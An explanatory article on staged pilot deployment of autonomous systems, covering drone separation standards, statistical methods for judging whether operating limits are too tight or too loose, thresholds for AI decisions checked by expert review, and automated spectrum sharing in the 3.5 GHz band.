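# Staged pilot deployment of autonomous systems in shared environments

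## Operating limits, predictions and supervised pilots

Staged pilot deployment is a way to introduce an autonomous system into a place where people and other systems are already at work. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Engineers first predict how much harm the system would do under various restrictions, and a regulator or operator uses the predictions to set the restrictions. The operator then runs the system on a small scale with people watching, and compares the results with the predictions. Depending on how they compare, the regulator or operator keeps, tightens or loosens the restrictions. Regulators and companies use versions of this method for drones, driverless taxis, radio transmitters, automated trading, medical software and programs that write code.

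A delivery drone often flies beyond its operator's sight, with nobody on board to look out for other aircraft, so it needs a set distance to keep from them. F3442/F3442M-23, a standard from the industry body ASTM International, defines a cylinder around the drone with a radius of 2,000 feet, extending 250 feet above and below it. The drone has to manoeuvre to keep crewed aircraft outside this cylinder, which engineers call the "hockey puck". The cylinder is an *operating limit*, a bound on what a system may do. Other operating limits restrict a system's speed, area, power level, price range or class of actions. Low-altitude airspace is a *shared environment* because the drone's actions affect people and machines that its operator does not control.

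Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure, so aviation researchers count near misses. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, give the usual definition of a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. A long-standing assumption about crewed aircraft is that this happens at least ten times as often as an actual collision.

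The *predicted effect* of a limit is the harm or interference expected under that limit, based on a model, simulation or offline test. For the drone, it is the chance that an aircraft entering the cylinder will have a near miss if neither it nor the drone manoeuvres. The *tolerated level* is the rate or amount of harm that the responsible body has decided to accept, which is 10% in this case. Unmanned Airspace's *MIT Lincoln Labs responds to FAA UAS BVLOS request for comment* summarises advice from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It describes a near-miss likelihood of 10% or less as the key design objective behind the cylinder. Together with the tenfold assumption, that implies at most about one collision per hundred entries without avoiding action.

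The *measured effect* is the harm or interference that people record once the drone flies, in this case how often aircraft entered the cylinder and how often a near miss followed. Either count means little without the *exposure*, which is the amount of operation it covers, measured in flights, miles, hours or decisions.

The 10% figure is a choice, and others are defensible. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from an FAA-funded university research alliance, argues that a drone should avoid other aircraft at least as well as two pilots flying by eyesight avoid each other today. The FAA had not yet reviewed that work when ASSURE updated it in October 2025.

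### Where a predicted limit comes from

The oldest way to set an operating limit is to derive it from a physical or statistical formula. *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011) treats "well clear", aviation's traditional phrase for a safe distance, as the point where collision risk first becomes unacceptable, and derives that boundary analytically.

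A formula also underlies ASSURE's eyesight yardstick. In its basic form, for clear air, the chance that someone in a cockpit has spotted an approaching aircraft by a given time is

P = 1 − exp(−β ∫ A/r² dt)

where A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance and β is a number for how attentively the person looks. The integral adds up the opportunity to see the aircraft over the whole approach. At twice the distance, the chance per second of spotting it falls to a quarter.

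The formula uses one β for all pilots, so it leaves out differences in how they search the sky. ASSURE used eye-tracking glasses in a study of 137 aircraft pilots and found that less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow range of angles, while more experienced pilots covered much more of the view. Averaging over these differences may give a fair figure for pilots as a whole but a poor one for a student flying near a training field.

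Simulation replaces the single equation with many hypothetical encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses recorded flights to build statistical models of air traffic that vary by region, airspace class and altitude. A computer draws encounters from a model, runs each one faster than real time and calculates the share that end in a near miss. Engineers can then change the limit and rerun the same encounters, a comparison that no formula of manageable size could make in as much detail.

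The result holds for traffic and behaviour like those in the model. MIT Lincoln Laboratory itself advised against using the 2,000-foot cylinder where small drones would often meet aircraft flying faster than 250 knots, according to Unmanned Airspace. Much of the support for such distances comes from "unmitigated" simulation, in which the aircraft take no avoiding action. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a project description, lists what that kind of analysis had yet to cover: the limits of the drone's sensors, whether remote operators can work with the rule, and whether pilots of other aircraft accept how the drone behaves. Engineers call the general problem the "reality gap". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns against overreliance on simulation for this reason. It treats simulation as a complement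 to live tests, whose results should be used to correct the simulation.

When a system mostly makes decisions rather than moves, developers usually test it offline by running it on past cases and comparing its answers with what happened. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes a version of this test for a program that controls a small satellite. Engineers feed the program telemetry from an earlier, comparable satellite and check its choices, such as whether it turns the solar panels to the sun when the battery is nearly empty.

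Offline tests use past cases, which are more complete and orderly than live ones. *TRIAGE*, a work on evaluating medical AI, names time pressure, missing information and interruptions as reasons why these tests can substantially overestimate reliability in a clinic. A more fundamental problem is that past data show the results of what people did, but not what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Statisticians can partly fill this gap with *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the results of one way of deciding from records of another. *AI as an intervention* recommends it as a step before randomised trials. It works only where the records include similar cases in which someone took the action the system would take.

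### From simulation to full deployment

An autonomous system usually starts in simulation or at a closed site, then moves through shadow operation, supervised operation and limited unsupervised operation before full deployment. Before moving to the next stage, the system must meet a condition written down in advance, called a *stage gate*. The order is a convention, and organisations merge or split the stages. The FAA refers to a "phased, incremental approach" to drones in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and Whitney and Melville divide the satellite program into six phases.

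A closed site adds real hardware to what simulation can offer. When ASSURE (2021) flew drones close to buildings and other obstacles, the tests confirmed that satellite positioning can become much worse there, making it harder for a drone to judge its distance from them. Field tests can also show which conditions a limit depends on. Unifly (2026), a company that sells drone-traffic software, reported from another ASSURE project that its services could support the established separation distances when surveillance and communication links were good enough, though this is the company's own account. A closed site doesn't test encounters with strangers, because the other participants know about the test and have agreed to it. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) covered several operators and traffic-service suppliers at once and still concluded that those services could mature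 further only through real-world operations.

*Shadow operation* means running the system on live inputs and recording its decisions without carrying them out. It measures performance on the cases that occur in practice, in their actual proportions. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers ran a program on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 to predict how long heart patients would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that they hid the predictions from clinicians so that the predictions could not influence how long patients stayed. Evaluators can also apply a planned limit to the logged decisions to estimate its *binding rate*, or how often the limit would stop or change the system's actions.

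Shadow operation cannot measure the effects of a system's decisions, because those decisions are never carried out. For anything that moves, the comparison also soon stops being valid. If a shadow program would have turned left but the aircraft flew straight on, every later input comes from a path the program would not have taken. There is also no agreed way to run shadow trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found that methods varied and lacked a common standard, so a pass in one hospital's trial may not mean much at another hospital.

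A *supervised pilot* is real operation at limited scale, in which people watch the system, can intervene and record its effects. Other people first encounter the system's own actions at this stage, so operators can measure their reactions, any harm and how often a supervisor had to step in. In the two main forms of supervision, a person either approves each action beforehand or watches and takes over when something looks wrong. For AI agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends explicit human approval, limited privileges and a fallback procedure that staff have already tested.

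Supervisors protect the public, but their interventions make it harder to measure how safe the system is on its own. After each intervention, engineers can only guess what would have happened without it. If they simulate the outcome, they rely on the same model the pilot was meant to check. Supervisors who approve actions all day may also begin to approve them by habit. A low rate of harm in a supervised pilot therefore reflects both the system and its supervisors.

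Limited unsupervised operation comes between the two. The system still works in a small area, in small numbers or on a short list of permitted actions, but nobody is ready to catch each mistake. In Whitney and Melville's last phase, for example, people approve types of action in advance and the satellite program chooses among them. They ran the program in orbit without giving it the authority to issue commands, and left both this phase and the one in which people approve individual actions for future work. The limited unsupervised stage is the first to measure how often errors cause harm when no supervisor intervenes, and whether the system can recover or stop safely by itself.

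Full deployment brings enough exposure to reveal rare harms, and it reaches places and seasons that the pilot didn't. It also lasts long enough for conditions to drift away from those of the tests. Monitoring has to continue for these reasons, and because the system itself changes, while evidence from a supervised pilot applies to the version tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering fresh validation after any modification to a model, its instructions or its permissions.

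### Model error and limit error

If the measured effect differs from the predicted effect, the model was wrong. Judging the limit instead requires comparing the measured effect with the tolerated level of harm. A limit is *too loose* if harm under it exceeds that level, and *too tight* if the responsible body could relax it and harm would still stay within that level.

Suppose a regulator tolerates 10 near misses per 100 entries into the drone's cylinder. The model predicts 4, but the supervised pilot measures 8, over enough entries that chance does not explain the difference. The operating limit is acceptable because 8 is below 10, but the model is off by a factor of two, and its makers should find out why before anyone uses it elsewhere. Now suppose the model had predicted 8 and the regulator then lowered the tolerance to 5. The operating limit would be too loose, even though the model's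 prediction was accurate.

The first US separation standard for larger drones set a horizontal distance of 4,000 feet, partly so that drones would not set off TCAS, the collision alarm that airliners carry. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019) judged that standard very safe but perhaps unnecessarily large for encounters with aircraft that have no TCAS. The extra distance required a radar too large and powerful for many smaller drones to carry. Researchers went on to study a radius of 2,200 feet for encounters with aircraft that lack TCAS.

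Low measured harm does not by itself prove that a limit is too tight. If the limit hardly ever binds, the system would have behaved in much the same way without it, so the good record is weak evidence about the limit either way. If the limit binds often and harm is still far below the tolerated level, the case for loosening is stronger, though only operation under a looser limit can show whether harm would stay within that level. A regulator can also fix the tolerated level and let the limit vary. According to Unmanned Airspace's summary, MIT Lincoln Laboratory advised that the FAA could exempt an operator from the 2,000-foot separation if the operator showed that a different separation, with extra precautions, kept the chance of a near miss at 10% or less.

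### Why sharing matters

On a fenced test range, what happens depends mostly on the drone's behaviour and the weather. In shared airspace, other people respond to the drone, and their responses become part of its measured effect. The FAA's proposed rule of August 2025 for flights beyond the operator's sight would in some cases give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments were about these right-of-way provisions. Under such a rule, a separation distance works only if the pilot of a small aeroplane notices the drone and gives way, but ASSURE's researchers assume that pilots typically cannot see small drones at all. A model of the drone alone leaves out these responses, which can also change as people learn what the drone does.

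A company that tests a machine on its own staff can ask for their consent and decide with them what risk is worth taking, but someone in a small aeroplane near a test flight has not volunteered. When a test could harm outsiders such as passers-by, patients or rival traders, the operator gains from a looser limit while others bear part of the harm. That is a good reason for a public body to set the tolerated level of harm and for someone other than the operator to check the measured effect. It is also a reason to count harm to outsiders separately, since an average over everyone can look acceptable while one group suffers most of the harm.

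Some effects appear only when multiple units operate together. Two drones that each correctly avoid the same helicopter may turn into each other's path, and a supervised pilot with one drone cannot reveal this, however many hours it flies. The measure of a near miss may also have to change. Weinert and colleagues argued that the 500-foot near-miss cylinder, sized for crewed aircraft, overstates the collision risk between two small drones, and they proposed smaller cylinders for such encounters.

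## Deciding from pilot data whether a limit is too tight or too loose

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on city pavements. Its engineers simulate the robots at several speeds, and the city sets a limit of 4 km/h. At that speed the model predicts 10 collisions with pedestrians in 5,000 hours, which is also the level the city tolerates. The company then runs a supervised pilot for 5,000 hours and counts the collisions. All the calculations that follow use this invented example.

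A limit that produces 10 collisions on average may produce 7 in one pilot and 13 in the next by luck. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Statisticians use this formula in reverse to find which averages could plausibly have produced the count. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the average at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the average at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time.

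| Collisions in 5,000 hours | 95% interval for the average | Verdict, if the city tolerates 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | The limit looks too tight |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | The pilot cannot tell |
| 18 | 10.7 to 28.4 | The limit looks too loose |

Any count from 4 to 17 collisions leaves the tolerated level of 10 inside the interval, so this pilot can detect only large differences from that level. If the true average were 5, the pilot would have only about a 27% chance of recording 3 or fewer collisions, the result needed to conclude that the average is below the tolerated level. Running the pilot for 20,000 hours instead of 5,000 would raise the chance of reaching that conclusion to about 95%.

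Because the predicted and tolerated levels are equal here, 3 collisions would also mean that the model overestimated the harm.

A common shortcut is to replace the exact interval with a bell-curve approximation, k ± 1.96√k. For 3 collisions this gives −0.4 to 6.4, which includes impossible negative values and puts the upper end far too low. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several well-known estimates of how many test miles self-driving cars need because they rely on this approximation, and it proposes a method for use when there have been zero to ten fatal crashes.

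The exact interval can also mislead because it assumes that collisions are independent. If the 18 collisions came from nine incidents in which a robot hit two people walking together, only the incidents are independent. The interval for nine incidents is 4.1 to 17.1, or about 8 to 34 collisions, which changes the verdict from "too loose" to "cannot tell". The pilot hours must also resemble those of later operation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a developer could easily accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, and a robot company could do the same on pavements at night.

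### When the pilot records no harm

Serious injuries are much rarer than collisions, so the pilot may record none at all. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of no injuries in T hours is e^(−rT). The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of leaving an empty record satisfies

e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

After 5,000 hours without a serious injury, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per 5,000 hours. This bound is one-sided, meaning it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The two-sided method in the table would give 3.7. A single injury would raise the one-sided bound to 4.7.

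"95% confidence" here means that robots with a higher injury rate than the one tested for would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that these robots are safe. Shorter tests are very easy to pass, even for a flawed system. If the system would cause one accident on average during the test, it still has a 37% chance of causing none.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

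That is the minimum mileage, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of the same size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that assumes no injuries would need only about 4 million miles. A pilot of ordinary size can therefore measure common, minor harms, but showing that severe harms are rare enough also requires other evidence.

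### What would happen beyond the limit

If the robots caused only 3 collisions at 4 km/h, the city will want to know how many they would cause at 6 km/h. The pilot has no data on this, because no robot drove that fast. The simulation can predict the number, but its prediction for 4 km/h was off by about a factor of three.

Shadow operation can partly show whether a speed limit is too tight or too loose. The software can log the speed it would have chosen without the limit, so engineers can see where it would have gone faster and who was nearby, but not whether a pedestrian would have stepped aside in time. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for approving AI agents in businesses, distinguishes rules that can be tested on saved runs from rules that can't. If a supervisor only accepts or rejects finished work, engineers can test many rules on the same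 saved runs, since the rule does not affect how the work was done. If the rule changes what happens next, as a speed limit does, they have to run or simulate the system again under each rule.

Supervisors' interventions give some evidence about the system's more dangerous choices. When a supervisor stops a robot, engineers can use data from just before the stop to simulate what the robot would have done. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, and that the simulated result depends on the model used. They also recommend recording which kind of error occurred. A log that does not distinguish needless interventions from missed ones can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious.

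Counting how often supervisors take over is a poor substitute for the replay. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call this measure misleading and potentially dangerous as an indicator of safety, partly because it gives companies a reason to improve the take-over rate instead of safety itself. They add that better software may make drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so that they take over less often when they need to.

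Near misses occur more often than collisions, so they give a precise estimate sooner. If a robot has 20 near misses with pedestrians for every collision, the model's 10 collisions correspond to 200 near misses, enough to estimate the near-miss rate to within about 14%. But the ratio may change with speed. At 6 km/h pedestrians have less time to move, so there might be one collision for every 10 near misses, and collisions would double even if near misses stayed the same. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the link between such early indicators and actual accidents as a major open concern for self-driving cars.

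Driving faster is the only way to get direct evidence about a faster speed. The city could raise the limit to 4.5 km/h, wait for another 5,000 hours of data and then consider 5 km/h. This reduces the harm from a bad guess, but it is slow, and each step exposes pedestrians to an unmeasured risk. Small steps can also hide a large change. If each step raises collisions by 20%, no single increase will be distinguishable from random variation, yet after five steps an average of 5 collisions will have become more than 12. The city should therefore compare each step with the tolerated level, not just with the previous step, and be willing to return to a lower limit.

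### How often the limit binds

The binding rate helps the city decide whether a higher speed limit is worth testing. If the robots caused 3 collisions and the limit held them back for 40% of their hours, raising it would probably speed up deliveries. If it held them back for only 1% of their hours, the low collision count is weak evidence about the limit, and raising it would bring little benefit.

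The binding rate is just as informative when harm is high. If there were 18 collisions and the limit rarely bound, lowering it from 4 to 3.5 km/h might do little, because most of the collisions would have happened at speeds below both limits. The robots may need a different restriction, such as a minimum distance from doorways. If the limit bound often, lowering it is more likely to help, but engineers should first check whether the limit itself is causing collisions. For example, a robot that slows abruptly to stay under the limit may be hit by someone walking behind it.

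The company should record whether the limit was binding, meaning that it was actually constraining the system, at the time of each collision. It should also count operating hours separately for when the limit was binding and when it wasn't. Three collisions in 2,000 binding hours and none in 3,000 non-binding hours suggest a different problem than if all three had happened in the non-binding hours, although such small numbers can't settle which problem it is.

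A high binding rate may mean that a limit is too tight, or that it is stopping many dangerous actions. The rate can also fall while the limit restricts the robots as much as before, because software retrained under the limit may stop choosing higher speeds. Logging the speeds that an unchanged version of the software would have chosen helps developers detect this.

### Combining the pilot with earlier evidence

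The calculations so far use only the pilot hours, but the engineers also had earlier evidence from simulations, closed-site tests and perhaps thorough checks of a simple emergency brake. *Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with the pilot data. It starts from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rates of harm, and updates them as the data arrive.

Choosing the prior is difficult because an engineer may have good reason to be 90% sure that the rate is below a certain figure, but no basis for spreading that 90% over the rates below it. With few or no events, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the conclusion. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer specifies only the statement they can defend, and the analysis uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable result.

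The worst case has a simple form when the pilot records no harm. Let ε be the rate the engineers aimed for, θ their confidence before the pilot that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the city wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. After T hours without harm, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is approximately

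c = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

For the robots, p is the tolerated 2 collisions per 1,000 hours. If the engineers were already 90% sure that the rate was at most a tenth of that, 415 hours without a collision would give 95% confidence that it was at most p. The 3/T rule would require about 1,500 hours.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, made the same comparison using Kalra and Paddock's figures. The requirement fell from 275 million miles to 69 million if engineers were already 90% sure that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million if they were only 10% sure. After accidents, the method also requires many more miles than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, chosen to match a case in Kalra and Paddock's report, it required about 79 billion miles instead of 5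 billion.

The calculation depends heavily on the 90% prior confidence, which comes from people who may be wrong or have an interest in the answer. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful safety assessments made before operation proved badly mistaken. Even a small doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system with a 90% chance of a mishap probability of 1 in 10 million per mission and a 10% chance of 1 in 100. The overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt. The prior confidence should therefore be assessed by someone independent of the developer, and the calculation repeated with lower values.

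A prior that is conservative for one quantity may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for confidence that the rate is below p differs from the one for the expected rate. An analyst who uses the first prior to estimate the expected rate will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Expanding a pilot step by step

A city can allow robots another month of operation without proving that they will be safe forever. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much longer a system can run before its chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. They call this the *confidence horizon*. Every mishap-free period extends it, which justifies more operation, which can extend it again, a process they call "confidence bootstrapping".

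As a simplified example, suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the robots will practically never cause a serious injury, but cannot say how dangerous the robots would be otherwise. Before the pilot, they can promise only a 90% chance of no serious injury, since a bad robot might hurt someone in its first hour. After 500 hours without a serious injury, robots that dangerous are much less likely. Even under the least favourable assumption about the other 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that the next 1,500 hours will also pass without one. If they do, the company has 2,000 hours of evidence, and the same reasoning gives at least a 95% chance for the next 6,000.

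The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the robots drove 500 hours last month, a further 1,500 hours will take three months with a fleet of constant size. If the fleet doubles at the start of each month, it will drive 1,000 hours in the first month and the remaining 500 in the first quarter of the second month. Bishop and colleagues show how a regulator can calculate the fastest growth it should allow from the level of risk that is acceptable.

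The method suits early deployment, when the alternatives are a guess and an impractical test. But it assumes that mishaps are independent and that their probability stays constant, and every software update or new district puts that in doubt. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), relaxes the independence assumption. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, one of Zhao's co-authors concedes that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails when all the evidence counts in full will also fail when some of it doesn't.

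### When operating conditions change

When a company moves robots with a good record to a new district, their hours in the old one should count as evidence, but not in full. Zhao and colleagues studied this for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, just enough to support the claim that it was no more dangerous than human drivers there. To support the same claim in a second city, the car needed no new test miles if assessors were certain that the city was no more dangerous for it, about 19 million if they were 99% sure, and 170 million if they were 80% sure.

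The last figure is larger than the 69 million required in the first city because the assessors started with a weaker belief. In the first city, they began with 90% confidence that the car met its safety goal. For the second, they believed only that it was probably no worse than the first. A small doubt about whether two places are alike can therefore greatly change the figure required.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give the example of a car that stays in the same city while the season changes from winter to summer. Difficult situations, such as rain or darkness in heavy traffic, make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They also assume 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000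 driving scenarios in each season. They want to support the claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, which is about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

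The eight-to-one rate is specific to this example and shouldn't be applied to the robots. The short paper omits the proof of its theorem and leaves changes to the car's own software for later work. The direction of the change also matters. A company that tested in summer could not use the same argument to start operating in winter, because it would have no reason to think winter was at least as safe.

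### Choosing a threshold for AI decisions

For an AI system that answers questions or makes decisions, the operating limit is often a minimum score for acting alone. Below that score, the system must pass the case to a person. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a six-step procedure for choosing this threshold from pilot cases that experts have reviewed. In the paper's setting, one AI model writes an answer and a second model scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to a maximum number of rounds.

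1. Before the pilot, the organisation writes down the highest error rate it will accept among released answers and how sure it wants to be of meeting it. Cho and Sun use 5% and 90%. It also lists the candidate thresholds and round limits, and fixes the number of expert reviews.
2. For each pilot case, the computer picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
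3. An expert marks every passing answer as right or wrong. The pilot ends after the fixed number of reviews, whatever they show.
4. For each candidate rule, the organisation counts the reviewed answers that the rule would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 5%. A very low probability is evidence that the rule is better than that.
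5. The organisation demands stronger evidence than it would for a single rule, because with many candidates a bad one may pass by luck. Cho and Sun use a standard correction, the weighted Holm method, which keeps the chance of approving any bad rule at or below 10%.
6. Among the approved rules, the organisation adopts the one that releases the largest share of answers, and keeps it fixed. If no rule passes, people continue to handle every case.

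The correction in the fifth step noticeably increases the number of reviews needed. If the organisation tested only one rule and found no errors in the reviewed answers, it would need 45 reviews to approve the rule, because 0.95^45 is just under 10%. Cho and Sun compared 30 rules, with three thresholds and up to ten rounds. Under their correction, 88 reviewed answers with no errors are enough to guarantee approval of a rule that uses all ten rounds.

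One test of the procedure used questions about company financial reports. With 1,000 reviews, the chosen rules released an average of only 2.50% of answers, because no rule passed in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000 reviews, the average rose to 24.17%. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2% in both cases. The AI system was the same, but the additional reviews provided enough evidence to approve a rule that was already good. When a pilot keeps a limit tight, the reason may therefore be too little evidence rather than a poor system.

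Requiring several high scores in a row from the second model, without any expert reviews, worked badly. Most versions of that rule released over three quarters of the answers but exceeded the 5% error limit. The strictest versions stayed within the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers.

The number of reviews needed roughly quadruples when the margin between the true error rate and the limit is halved. In simulations, a system with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed about 600 reviews to reach its target reliably, while one that was one point below needed 16,300.

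The guarantee holds only while the AI models stay the same, future cases resemble the pilot cases, and the experts' judgments are correct. In the financial test, the judgments came from a benchmark's answer key and a corrected grading program, and a researcher examined unclear cases. The study therefore provides little evidence of how busy professionals would perform as reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues use a simpler method. They choose a rule using one set of cases, then test it unchanged on another set. They approve the rule only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability clears the target. An organisation that changes the rule after seeing the test results needs a fresh set of cases to test it again. This method avoids the need to correct for testing many candidate rules, but the cases reserved for the final test can't be used to choose the rule.

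### Looking at the data before the pilot ends

Under both approaches, the organisation may not keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. The same problem arises when the robot company checks its collision count during the pilot. Suppose the true average is exactly the tolerated 10 per 5,000 hours. If the company calculates the interval once, at the end, it will wrongly call the limit too tight or too loose about 2.5% of the time, which is below the nominal 5% because collisions come in whole numbers. If it calculates the interval every 1,000 hours and stops as soon as the tolerated level falls outside it, it will be wrong nearly 9% of the time. For example, it would end the pilot if, by luck, there were no collisions in the first 2,000 hours.

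The company can avoid this by fixing the length of the pilot in advance, or by planning the number of checks and requiring stronger evidence at each. With five checks, using a 99% interval each time keeps the total chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5%, though it also makes the pilot more likely to end without a clear answer. Statisticians have developed more efficient schemes, but all of them require the company to write down its rule before it sees the data.

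The city should be able to halt the robots after one frightening accident, whatever the interval, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a second accident. Data from a pilot that stopped right after a bad week will, however, tend to make the long-run rate look too high. Loosening a limit early after a good week is more dangerous, because it exposes more people when the low count may have been luck.

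### Weighing the two mistakes

A 95% interval treats "too tight" and "too loose" alike, although the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let B be the benefit lost if the city keeps a limit that it could safely have loosened, and H the cost of loosening it when harm then exceeds the tolerated level. If q is the probability that loosening would be safe, the expected gain from loosening is qB and the expected loss is (1 − q)H. The city should loosen the limit only when

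q > H / (H + B)

If mistakenly loosening a limit is four times as bad as missing an opportunity to loosen it, the city should be at least 80% sure that the looser limit is acceptable before adopting it. Suppose that, according to the model, going from 4 to 5 km/h would raise collisions by half. To keep the average within 10 collisions at 5 km/h, the average at 4 km/h has to be below 6.7. If all possible averages were considered equally likely before the pilot, 3 collisions in the pilot would make this about 90% probable, and 7 would make it about 35% probable. The city should then try 5 km/h after 3 collisions and stay at 4 km/h after 7. Both probabilities depend on the model's estimate of how speed affects collisions, which the pilot has not tested.

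The values assigned to the possible harms matter as much as the data. A company that would bear only half of H itself would want to loosen the limit at 67% certainty instead of 80%. The harms of a limit that is too tight are also easy to miss. Very slow robots, for example, may block the pavement and force people with prams into the road. When the harm is a death, H is hard to state, and the formula is most useful for showing how sure the city would have to be under different values of H and whether the pilot could ever make it that sure.

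### When ten robots become a thousand

So far we have assumed that harm grows in proportion to hours of operation. This is reasonable for a robot that meets only pedestrians, but robots also meet each other. A fleet of n robots contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 robots make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. A fleet 100 times larger therefore has 11,100 times as many pairs.

Suppose each pair of robots has a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of blocking each other in a way that injures someone. Ten robots would cause such an injury about once in 185 years, so no pilot of that size would reveal the problem. A thousand robots would cause about five a month. A confidence horizon that the company calculated from ten robots would not allow for these injuries, however long those ten had run.

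The number of pairs of robots is a rough upper limit on how fast encounters between them can grow, because two robots in different suburbs never meet. If the company spreads new robots over new districts at the same density, encounters will grow roughly in line with the fleet. If it adds them to the same streets, or sends them all through one depot, the growth will be closer to that of the number of pairs. The company can learn something from a small fleet by putting all ten robots on one busy street, where they meet far more often than in normal service. It still won't see a queue of fifty robots outside a station, or a faulty update that stops a thousand of them at once. A stage gate for fleet growth should therefore limit the number of robots in any one area as well as the total, and the company should count collisions between robots separately from the start.

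## Automated spectrum sharing in the 3.5 GHz band

US Navy ships carry radars that operate around 3.5 GHz, at frequencies that also suit mobile phones and wireless internet. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial radio in the United States, let commercial users share the frequencies from 3550 to 3700 MHz with the radars, under an arrangement called the *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (CBRS). Military radars have first claim on the band, companies with priority licences come second, and everyone else may use the remaining frequencies for free. Neenan (2026), in *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*, reports an industry-commissioned count of more than 442,000 transmitters in the band by June 2026.

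Software called a *Spectrum Access System* (SAS) decides which of these transmitters may operate. Several companies run one with FCC approval. A transmitter must register with a SAS, which grants or refuses it a channel and power level without a person approving each decision. When a radar becomes active, FCC rules give the SAS 300 seconds to confirm that any transmitter that might interfere with the radar has stopped or changed channel. The operating limit here is the list of transmitters that must stop.

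The radars may appear in *dynamic protection areas*, mapped patches of sea or land. About 50 of these areas line the coasts of the contiguous United States. There, sensors detect ship radars and alert the SAS, according to FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024). Near military test and training sites, staff reserve frequencies through an online calendar. The areas surrounding eleven ground-based radars that operate just below the band are always protected. The dynamic areas replaced fixed exclusion zones, which would have kept transmitters away from the coast even when no radar was there.

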